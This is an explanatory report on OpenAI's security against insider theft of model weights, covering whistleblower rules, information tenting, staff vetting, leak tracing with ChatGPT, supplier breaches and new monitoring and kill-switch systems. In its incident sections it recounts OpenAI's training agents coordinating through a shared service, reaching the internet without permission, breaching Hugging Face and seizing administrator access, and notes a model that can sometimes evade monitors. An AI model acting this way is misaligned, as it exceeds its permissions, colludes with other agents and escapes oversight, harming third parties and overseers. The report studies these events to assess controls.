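That month, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and should never have had a provision allowing it. He said he hadn't known about the provision and called it "one of the few times I've been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI." OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement terms. The provision could have discouraged staff from speaking even if OpenAI never enforced it, so the small number of public complaints before that date is weak evidence that staff were satisfied. The Senate testimony is biased in the other direction, because people who thought OpenAI's security was fine had little reason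 to testify.

Duties of confidentiality remained. In June 2024, current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which Saunders signed and attached to his testimony. The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

1. They would not enforce agreements against criticism about risk, or punish critics financially.
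2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The exception for trade secrets helps explain why the accounts give so few specifics. The details of a flaw in OpenAI's storage system are probably a trade secret, and publishing them before the flaw is fixed would help thieves. A former engineer can therefore say in public that hundreds of people could have stolen GPT-4, but he should give the facts a reader would need to check that claim to a regulator or an auditor instead.

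The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because they focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet regulated. For example, if an engineer had discovered in 2023 that any colleague could copy GPT-4's weights, that weak security would probably not have been illegal.

California has since changed this in part. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or their managers, and requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel. The protections cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who found a vulnerability in the storage system might not be protected.

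That engineer may have another route, because the Act requires large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and an older Californian law protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to the government. An engineer who found colleagues reading unreleased weights without the approvals listed in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework could probably report it as a breach of the Act, with legal protection.

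## What changed in 2025, and how does OpenAI manage insider risk?

In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had begun restricting what its staff could see and discuss. A year earlier, Aschenbrenner had said publicly that far too many people at AI laboratories knew the most valuable secrets.

The newspaper's sources were several unnamed people close to the company, one of them close to its security team. OpenAI commented only in general terms. Many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same article and so don't corroborate it.

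### What the Financial Times reported

The best-known measure is information tenting. Staff can see and discuss a tented project only if the company has cleared them, or "read them in". OpenAI tented o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, while developing it in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only cleared employees could talk about o1 in shared office space.

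One person complained that "you either had everything or nothing". The early version kept the project from the rest of the company but did little to divide it internally. OpenAI later began clearing people for only the parts they needed. Under least privilege, an engineer who prepares training data would see the data but not the training method. If every member of a tent can see both, one dishonest member can take both.

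The sources also described:

- fingerprint scanners for some areas of the offices
- offline computers for proprietary technology
- a block on internet connections that nobody had approved
- tougher entry rules at data centres
- closer vetting of staff
- a larger security team, with Dane Stuckey, formerly of the data company Palantir, as chief information security officer and the retired US general Paul Nakasone on the board.

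The retellings differ on how much OpenAI took offline. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) mentions "portions" of its infrastructure, while City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* mentions sensitive projects. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that internal systems in general stay offline unless they have explicit approval. This last version is hard to believe. After the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, OpenAI said it had paused the frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access. If those clusters had been offline since 2025, internet access would not have been a concern.

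OpenAI told the Financial Times that it was "investing heavily in our security and privacy programs" and was not responding to a particular incident.

### How much was new

Much of the reported overhaul dates from 2024 or repeats what OpenAI had already claimed.

| Reported in July 2025 | Already public | What the report adds |
|---|---|---|
| Block on unapproved internet connections | OpenAI claimed this for its research environment in June 2024 | Possibly wider coverage |
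| Offline computers for proprietary technology | In May 2024 OpenAI wanted sensitive systems that could run offline | Apparently a first use, on an unknown scale |
| Information tenting | In May 2024 OpenAI claimed need-to-know access to its most valuable algorithmic secrets | A named project, and limits on conversation as well as files |
| Fingerprint scanners | No specific claim | A new physical check |
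| Tougher entry to data centres | In March 2025 OpenAI promised "advanced access controls" as it expanded | A claim that the rules have changed, without detail |
| Closer vetting | The Financial Times reported this in June 2024 | The word "enhanced" |
| Senior appointments | Nakasone joined the board in June 2024 and Stuckey arrived that October | Nothing |

Of the measures reported in 2025, the rule on internet connections is the clearest repeat of an earlier one. OpenAI may have extended it to more systems or enforced it better, or reporters may have mistaken an old rule for a new one. Wider coverage seems most likely, because SiliconANGLE's article describes a "hardened" approach across internal systems, while the June 2024 post covered only the research environment. OpenAI may also have improved enforcement, but the pause in 2026 suggests that the rule still had gaps or generous exceptions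 a year later.

Tenting looks like a real change in practice, even though OpenAI had already claimed to restrict its most valuable secrets. It is also the measure that fits worst with other accounts. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenAI restricted access to code between teams, whereas Reuters' sources said that anyone with access to the main code repository could see details of many unrelated projects. Both may be right if OpenAI moved tented projects into the separate repositories it says it keeps for sensitive work, which would leave much of its ordinary research outside any tent.

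### Whether DeepSeek caused it

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, and DeepSeek did not comment. A person close to OpenAI's security team told the Financial Times that the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

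DeepSeek can't have prompted the first security changes, because McKay dates them to the summer of 2024, months before R1. The Strawberry tent also existed months before R1, since OpenAI released a preview of o1 that September. The sources claimed only that DeepSeek accelerated the work, which is consistent with these dates.

The larger problem with the explanation is that the reported measures would barely affect distillation, since a rival needs only customer accounts or access bought through a reseller. The rival can train its own model to imitate the stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its model's answers and train its model on the grades, as Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters describe. Even if OpenAI told nobody how it built o1, customers could still query it.

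| | Distillation | Theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier needs | Ordinary customer access | A way into storage, or into a machine that is running the model |
| What he gets | An imitation, strongest on the kinds of question he asked | The model itself, which he can retrain to drop its refusals |
| What hinders him | Identity checks, limits on use, a search for suspicious patterns in requests, shorter or less revealing answers | Approval rules, blocked outgoing traffic, encryption |
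| Effect of tenting | None | Limited, unless the tent also controls who can read the files |
| Where he leaves traces | Records of customer use | Storage and network logs |

When OpenAI launched o1, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the raw text, partly for competitive reasons. Hiding the raw text can help defend against distillation. The FT's sources also said OpenAI had added measures against distillation, but did not describe them.

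Whatever these measures were, OpenAI's February 2026 memo to a US House committee suggests they had not eliminated distillation, as the Taipei Times (2026) noted. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around its restrictions by using third-party routers, services that pass on requests and hide where they came from. It also accused DeepSeek staff of writing code to collect answers automatically. These are accusations against a competitor, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate the failure of its own defences unless it wanted government help, which it may well have.

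Other labs have the same problem. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, describes a campaign against Anthropic's Claude in which the Chinese company MiniMax used over 13 million exchanges with the model, without access to Anthropic's files.

A better argument for a link between DeepSeek and the tents is that R1 showed how quickly a competitor could catch up in the kind of model that o1 had introduced. If OpenAI's lead lasted only months, a leaked training method could erase it, so the company had more reason to guard its methods whether or not DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. This explanation would also be consistent with OpenAI's denial that it was responding to an incident, provided "incident" means a breach.

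The reported measures would do more against the kinds of theft described earlier. If OpenAI had used tents to restrict its messages in 2023, the hacker who got into its company-wide Slack channels would probably have found less about GPT-4. A tent also limits what a journalist can learn from an employee on another team, and a fingerprint scanner stops someone who has borrowed a badge. Keeping computers offline stops a remote hacker from copying files from them directly.

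### OpenAI's own account in March 2025

OpenAI published *Security on the Path to AGI* between the release of R1 and the Financial Times article. It is mostly about outsiders: the people OpenAI paid to find weaknesses and the attackers it expected to become more persistent. It does not disclose that the company was restricting its staff.

The most concrete change was to its bug bounty, a scheme that pays people who report security flaws. OpenAI raised the top payment from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional findings and added temporary bonuses for certain categories. A flaw that led to the weights of a leading model would probably be worth far more to a foreign intelligence service, so the bounty mainly attracts people who would rather not sell to one. The company also said it had funded 28 research projects from over a thousand applications in two years, and that it had shared details of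 a phishing campaign against its employees with other AI laboratories. (Phishing means tricking people into handing over passwords or running malicious files.)

An outsider who phishes an employee successfully can use that employee's account, and the logs then record the outsider's activity as the employee's. But the post doesn't discuss staff vetting, tenting or insider investigations, even though the FT's sources say work on some of these had begun in 2024, and it doesn't mention distillation. OpenAI may have had good reasons to leave these subjects out, since a bounty works only if people hear about it, while surveillance of staff works better if they know little about it. The post is therefore poor evidence of how well or badly OpenAI manages insider risk.

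### The insider-risk programme

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased model weights. In a May 2024 job advertisement, OpenAI sought an insider risk investigator "as a part of our commitment to the White House". In its February 2025 update on voluntary commitments, OpenAI said it had made "significant investments in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure. This statement closely follows the wording of the pledge and implies that the company considers it kept, but doesn't explain how.

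The Frontier Governance Framework of 2026 adds screening, training and monitoring. For anything more specific, the best public evidence is the company's recruitment.

OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* is a job listing for someone who would work with the legal and HR departments to investigate suspicious activity. The job uses three techniques. User behaviour analytics compares what a person does with their usual pattern and might flag a researcher who suddenly opens files from forty projects. Data loss prevention checks data leaving a laptop or account, for example by email, and can block it. Open-source intelligence means searching public material, such as social media and company registers. OpenAI also advertised for a separate *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, so open-source intelligence was more than a minor duty.

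The analytics would have difficulty flagging the researcher in the earlier example, who has a valid grant to read unreleased weights. Reading them is her job, so the first copy looks normal. The analytics are more likely to detect a second copy in an unusual place.

False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose a company monitors 5,000 people, one of whom is stealing, and its software wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones each month. Investigators would have to look into about 50 innocent people a month, even if the software never missed a real case. Making the software flag fewer people would reduce false alarms but make a careful thief easier to miss. This is presumably why OpenAI has also advertised for engineers to tune the alerts, in *Insider Risk Detection Engineer* (April 2025) and *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* (online in September 2026). The 2026 role covers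 access abuse, theft of intellectual property and "novel risks emerging within AI infrastructure", and the engineer must weigh preventive controls against the friction they cause. It pays up to $385,000 a year plus equity.

OpenAI has extended its insider-risk work to hardware. *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator*, a 2026 job listing, describes a person who would look for early signs of leaks or insider activity in sensitive programmes. The problem now includes people at factories and suppliers, whom OpenAI does not employ and whose laptops it does not control.

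Wccftech's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which OpenAI confirmed. The dismissals seem to date from 2025, since the article refers to new US rules that year on exporting AI software. They could have followed poor work, a reorganisation or misconduct. Insider-risk investigators are themselves insiders with unusually wide access, and outsiders don't know who monitors them.

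### Vetting

By June 2024 OpenAI and Google had begun screening staff and applicants more closely over fears of Chinese espionage, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*, which summarised another Financial Times report. Saxena reports in Asia Financial that a security analyst told the newspaper that ties to certain countries can make people vulnerable to exploitation even if they wish the company no harm. Strider Technologies, one of the private firms that now sell this kind of screening, uses AI to check people against the methods foreign agencies use, such as recruitment schemes with high pay, and flags some for a closer look.

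It isn't known whether OpenAI buys such a service. Its September 2026 job listing mentions background checks and says the company will consider qualified applicants with criminal records, as local law requires. A check for convictions is useful against fraud, but it would not reveal that a foreign security service was visiting someone's parents.

Screening by foreign ties also catches many innocent people. City AM reported that a large proportion of Silicon Valley's technical staff are of Asian descent, and that the clampdown came amid concern about xenophobia in high-trust jobs. Continued monitoring and approval rules can both apply to everyone. Monitoring also covers employees who were honest when hired but later ran into debt or came to resent a manager.

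In April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to the heads of nine AI companies, including Sam Altman. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026) emphasised that they were concerned with insider access as well as hacking. In the letter, reproduced in Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026), they asked how many people have privileged access to weights or related assets, how many of them are Chinese nationals, how the numbers have changed, and whether each company believes it can currently protect its weights from China. A full answer from OpenAI would reveal how many people already have access, which is the biggest gap in its statements on approval rules.

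### Tracing leaks with ChatGPT

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that OpenAI used a special version of ChatGPT to look for the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to this version, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack and email messages. It finds files and channels that contain the published information and lists the people who had access to them, though the method may never have caught anyone.

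OpenAI had hinted at something like this in its undated statement on partnerships with foreign governments. It promised "explicit and continuous oversight" of everyone with access to its systems, and said this included "new and novel uses of our models".

In a hypothetical leak, an article contains a model's codename, its planned release date and a remark from a meeting. If 400 people could open a file with the codename, 60 were in the channel that discussed the date and 15 had the meeting notes, perhaps five had access to all three. Tenting limits how many people have access to each detail, so the technique can narrow the search further.

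The overlap identifies people who could have known all three facts, but the leaker may not be among them. A reporter might have got each fact from a different person outside the five, and people repeat things over lunch that no log records. An investigator who treats the five as suspects from the start could do a lot of harm.

The tool also conflicts with least privilege. To be useful, it needs to read almost everything, including material inside the tents, so anyone who could query it freely could learn about projects they aren't cleared for. A hacker who took over an investigator's account could use it the same way. The public accounts don't cover who may use the tool or whether OpenAI records the queries.

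### Dismissals

OpenAI has dismissed several people for leaking or misusing information. In April 2024 it fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks.

OpenAI also fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, websites where people bet on future events. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told staff about the firing in early 2026, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the person or describe the trades.

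On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three more people. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling*, the Wall Street Journal identified them as safety researchers and said their alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside AI-safety organisation that was helping to analyse OpenAI's models. OpenAI did not confirm the names, and neither the organisation nor the material is publicly known. OpenAI said in its full statement, printed in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), that the three had broken its policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. "Accessing" may mean that they opened material they should not have, which is a separate offence from sharing it, but OpenAI didn't elaborate.

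These cases show that OpenAI investigates staff and acts on what it finds, but they show much less about its ability to catch someone stealing weights. All the reported cases concern information rather than weights, and in some the evidence may have come from outside the company, such as a published article or an unusual bet. A spy who copied a file and told nobody would not leave that kind of evidence.

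### Leaks and safety concerns

The October dismissals became public days after The New York Times reported that executives had ignored employees' warnings about security. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, treats them as a conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny. One of the three dismissed employees had said publicly that he was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, whose staff spent six days in OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. But Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the Journal did not link the dismissals to that work.

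OpenAI has a reasonable case for strict limits on sharing documents, even with well-meaning outsiders. A small nonprofit is likely to have weaker security than OpenAI, so a spy might find it easier to steal a document there. An approval system also can't work if each employee decides which outsiders deserve an exception. From the logs alone, a researcher who sends files to a safety group looks much like one who sends them to a competitor.

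However, outside evaluators depend heavily on what a company chooses to give them. METR based its report on material OpenAI provided. If something important were missing, OpenAI's own researchers would be the most likely to know, and they would risk their jobs by handing it over.

The protections OpenAI has described don't resolve this. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for taking concerns to federal authorities. After Senator Grassley took up the matter, a spokesperson said that the company's whistleblower policy protects employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). That assurance doesn't extend to an independent safety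 organisation, which the signatories of the 2024 open letter had wanted staff to be able to approach.

OpenAI also promised in August 2024 not to enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual, as NDTV reported. This leaves people free to criticise the company, but they still can't lawfully publish confidential records that might prove them right. For example, David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's safety staff, attacked the company's "unimpeded optimism" in The Atlantic when he resigned in September 2026.

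Leak investigations could discourage even protected reports. An engineer who wants to show a regulator that colleagues are reading weights without approval would probably need to collect some evidence, and the software that looks for unusual file access could flag her for it. The law may forbid OpenAI from punishing her, but by then the company may know who she is. Insider-risk investigators work with HR and legal staff, who would also handle any dispute over retaliation. OpenAI could separate these roles by having someone who reports to the board review any leak inquiry that involves a person who has raised a safety concern.

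It could also give staff a quick way to ask permission to share specific material with an outside evaluator, with a deadline for the answer and a right to appeal to someone outside their management. This would help security too, because an employee who expects a decision within a week has less reason to send the file without permission.

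## What have known incidents shown about the controls?

OpenAI aimed the tents, vetting and staff monitoring of 2024 and 2025 mainly at its own employees. Most of the incidents it has disclosed since then came from suppliers or its own AI agents.

### Outsiders and suppliers, 2023 to May 2026

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI staff discussed their work. OpenAI told its employees and board that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from The New York Times. The newspaper's sources said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. They also said OpenAI had not told the FBI, because executives believed he was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The controls on the research clusters did not protect what staff discussed in the forum, because the forum was outside the protected area.

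In 2024 a group that OpenAI suspected of being based in China emailed some of its staff, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Opening the attachment would have given the sender control of the recipient's computer. OpenAI disclosed the attempt that October, in a report on misuse of its models, and said its filters had blocked the messages sent to company inboxes. The group had also written to personal addresses, which those filters don't cover. Companies like to publicise attacks they have stopped, so the incident is little more than evidence that the company's email filters worked on one occasion.

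In November 2025 an attacker got data on OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that measured how developers used OpenAI's website, without breaching OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI announced the breach that month and stopped using Mixpanel. It said the attacker took names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no conversations, passwords or access keys.

Two incidents in spring 2026 came closer, because both involved outside software that OpenAI ran itself. Abraham (2026), in *OpenAI IDs Security Issue Involving Third-Party Tool*, reported for Reuters that malicious code had run in an automated process at OpenAI that held a signing certificate. Computers use the certificate to confirm that an app comes from its maker, so a thief could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI concluded that the code had "likely" not taken the certificate, but it stopped supporting older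 versions of its Mac apps. It attributed the incident to its own misconfiguration.

A month later, attackers tampered with TanStack, a widely used open-source package, and affected two OpenAI employees' devices. According to ARY News' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), a Reuters story, they took a limited number of credentials from OpenAI's code repositories. The company said it had found no evidence that they reached its production systems or intellectual property.

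"Likely not" and "no evidence" are honest but weaker than "no", and their reliability depends on how good the logs were. OpenAI did not say what the stolen credentials gave access to.

### OpenAI's own agents, May to July 2026

The most serious known intrusion into OpenAI's research environment came from its own models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) contains a timeline:

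- On 12 May an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart.
- On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. A team inside OpenAI noticed some of this behaviour late that month.
- On 4 July heavy activity by the agents knocked the shared service out. The security team opened an incident the next day, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents were online again.
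- On 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems.
- Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster.
- On 19 July a security alert finally led staff to the activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July. A week later, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

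OpenAI said the July events did not affect customer data, or the functions and availability of its products. However, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents reached credentials for several of the company's internal systems. In a separate test, another model from the same family as Astra used material that earlier agents had left behind to give itself new administrator rights. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it means the problem was not confined to one unusual model.

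In July, OpenAI described the test environment as "highly isolated", with one exception that let the models install software. The exception went through a shared service that had its own internet access. Rules like the egress rule of June 2024 limit which machines a program can contact, but not what a permitted machine will do on its behalf. OpenAI could have followed its rule exactly and still lost control of the traffic.

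The failure on 5 July had more to do with people. Those who handled the outage did not know what colleagues had seen in May, so they repaired the service without realising that agents had been using it to cooperate. Better logs would have helped only if somebody had connected the outage to what was seen in May.

### How long the public waited

| Incident | First public account | Delay |
|---|---|---|
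| Staff forum, early 2023 | The New York Times, July 2024 | More than a year |
| Phishing emails, 2024 | OpenAI, October 2024 | Probably some months |
| Mixpanel, November 2025 | OpenAI, the same month | Under three weeks |
| TanStack, May 2026 | OpenAI, the same week as the attack | Days |
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Five days for the attack, ten for OpenAI's part in it |
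| Agent online during training, September 2026 | OpenAI, the same month | Days |

OpenAI has become much quicker to disclose breaches. But in the cases from Mixpanel to Hugging Face, another company also knew about the breach, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep it secret. The September case is better evidence that OpenAI's habits have changed, because it discovered the agent's activity through its own monitoring.

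OpenAI now has a policy on disclosing such incidents. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), any employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if staff disagree. Leadership appoints that group, so the company still controls which incidents are published.

### Whether anyone has taken model weights

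No disclosed incident is known to have exposed OpenAI's model weights. The July intrusion leaves the most room for doubt. The agents controlled a cluster that supported virtual machines, and OpenAI has not described it as a place where it keeps weights. But the agents also reached secrets stored in the cloud, and weights are not on OpenAI's short list of what the events left unaffected, though that omission may mean nothing.

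The outside investigation is little help in assessing OpenAI's controls. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces the opening of the report by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research, who wrote that they had mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. The agents moved into OpenAI's own cluster mostly after that. The investigators also examined how the models behaved, not what OpenAI had lost. The security firm CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its understanding of what happened inside its network, but it did so as the company's adviser.

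The July events also show how a theft could go unnoticed. These agents crashed a service, yet OpenAI took nearly ten weeks from the first note to the alert that exposed them. A person who quietly copied one file would be harder to detect, unless OpenAI monitors its weight storage far more closely than it monitored that service, which it may well do.

The law doesn't require developers to disclose every theft either. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that this applies only once a model is on the market, and the main model behind the July attack never was. California's frontier AI law counts the theft of weights as a reportable safety incident only if it results in death or injury.

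The absence of a reported theft is only weak evidence that none has occurred, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody has stolen weights from OpenAI. If the company had a 50% chance of noticing a theft and a 60% chance of disclosing one it noticed, the public would hear of 30% of thefts. Hearing of none should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 7%.

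### What OpenAI changed, and what that implies

On 7 August OpenAI announced stricter controls for its more capable models, and on 18 August it described changes to its whole research environment. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*), but several of them correspond to what went wrong in July.

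A new control doesn't prove that OpenAI lacked one before, because the models had become far more capable since 2024. But OpenAI's reason for each change is some evidence of what controls it had before.

| June 2024 | August and September 2026 | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Extra isolation for some "higher-risk" tasks | Stronger isolation for all programs that run untrusted code, and for software that a model's output could compromise | OpenAI had trusted some programs that handled model output |
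| Outgoing traffic blocked, except to approved destinations | One compromised program or service should not be enough to open the internet | One had been enough |
| No account of services shared between jobs | Potentially vulnerable shared services removed | Jobs that looked separate had met in a common place |
| Expiring access to sensitive resources | Fewer standing privileges | Some permanent access had survived for two years |
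| A "mosaic" of undisclosed detection controls | Better collection and monitoring of security logs | OpenAI lacked some records, or watched them too little |
| Several approvers for weight storage | Added encryption and access controls for weights | Approval rules alone no longer seemed sufficient |

Of OpenAI's changes, removing standing privileges has the broadest effect beyond AI agents, because a hacker with a stolen account benefits from those privileges just as much. OpenAI hasn't said how many it removed.

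OpenAI's use of encryption is harder to interpret. After the July attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and cut researchers' access to it. If the encryption added protection, the weights had not been encrypted the same way before, though cloud storage may have encrypted them automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encrypted checkpoints and tighter access among the protections for Astra. OpenAI doesn't say who holds the keys, so it is unclear whether the encryption would stop a thief using a researcher's stolen account.

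OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of the models themselves. It had previously concentrated on the models its staff used and on its leading training runs, and had left out some other training and tests in which models used tools. On 18 August OpenAI said it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system works in stages:

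1. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity for every fragment of text it produces.
2. When they find something suspicious, more powerful AI systems study the model's reasoning and actions, looking for such things as data theft or attempts to disable safeguards.
3. If these conclude that the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
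4. The teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output. Training, which adjusts the weights, also uses a lot of compute but needs no such monitor. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) therefore overstated the figure as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If 6,000 of a cluster's 10,000 chips were producing output, monitoring them would take the equivalent of another 1,200 chips, or 12% of the cluster. That is still a lot of compute for a safeguard, and OpenAI will be tempted to cut it if it falls behind a competitor.

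To test the monitoring system, OpenAI replayed the record of the July events. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging but only partly independent, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when testers instruct it to. The system is built to catch models, so it would have no reasoning to read if an employee copied weights by hand.

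### The first Critical model and the missing standard

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, lacked a Critical security standard, and OpenAI had promised to halt development without one. A forum critic pointed out the gap soon after the release in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had more than a year to write the standard.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. OpenAI said Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release under our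 Preparedness Framework".

Version 2 of the framework was still in force, although Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way. No newer version appears to have come out by 4 December 2026.

Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If an internal requirement is enough, OpenAI had one by 18 August, when it wrote of a "new security bar" that Astra work had to meet, and its partial pause was a reasonable way to apply it. If the standard had to be in the framework, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra, which it did not do. Under either reading, the duty to halt arguably began on 7 August, before OpenAI had described the new bar, because OpenAI says it treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out.

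The looser reading is defensible, and OpenAI did accept real delays. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused AI development over safety. But the purpose of writing a standard in advance is to settle what is safe enough before anyone has a finished model to sell. Within about four weeks, OpenAI both set the standard for Astra and decided that Astra had met it, and outsiders could not see the standard.

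OpenAI's requirements for a Critical model are scattered across blog posts and the system card. These documents describe stronger isolation, encrypted checkpoints, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, tests that can block internal use, and an initial period of restricted use by staff. OpenAI could relax any of these measures for its next model without amending a policy or telling anyone.

### The September pause and safety cases

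On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI described its stronger network controls, an agent in training used a configuration error to get around them and send questions to a chatbot outside the company. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added two independent layers of blocking.

Detection worked much better than in July. The monitors flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. But 日本時事新聞 reports that staff took two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the August procedure, they should have paused it if they couldn't dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes. A model reaching the internet from a closed environment seems to be just what that rule is for, though staff may have judged the breach too minor.

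The network controls also had a disappointing result. In August, OpenAI said it had designed them so that compromising a single program or service would not be enough to give access to the internet. One month later, a single configuration error gave an agent limited internet access. OpenAI has since moved to offline clusters, where a similar error should be less likely to do so.

OpenAI published its guidelines on safety cases on 28 September, during the pause. When a safety case is required, work waits until someone accepts the argument that it is safe, which reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI says its new requirements slow releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

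*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system OpenAI announced in November. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job gets an identification number, and each time it needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If a monitor or a person cancels the job, the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, it refuses all requests.

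This is a clear improvement on June 2024, when the clusters checked a job's technical settings but not whether anyone had argued that the work was safe. It lets staff stop work quickly once they decide to, but it would have saved little of the two and a half hours in September if they spent most of that time deciding. OpenAI has published little about who approves a safety case or how often they reject one.

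Control Room also has no obvious way to stop someone from stealing model weights. It cuts off a model's output, but a thief can copy a weight file from storage without the model producing any output.

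## Which outside organisations hold or host OpenAI's model weights?

OpenAI's approval rules, staff vetting and Control Room apply inside OpenAI. Other companies own most of the computers that run its models, and a few organisations hold copies of the weights and run them themselves. Each arrangement determines who could read a copy and whose rules those people work under.

| Arrangement | Who controls the software | Who could read the weights | Whose staff rules apply | Known cases |
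|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | OpenAI | OpenAI staff with access and, in principle, host staff who can get beneath OpenAI's software | OpenAI's for logins, the host's for buildings and hardware | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon |
| A partner's own copy | The partner | The partner's staff, if its systems let anyone read them | The partner's | Microsoft's Azure service, Amazon's Bedrock |
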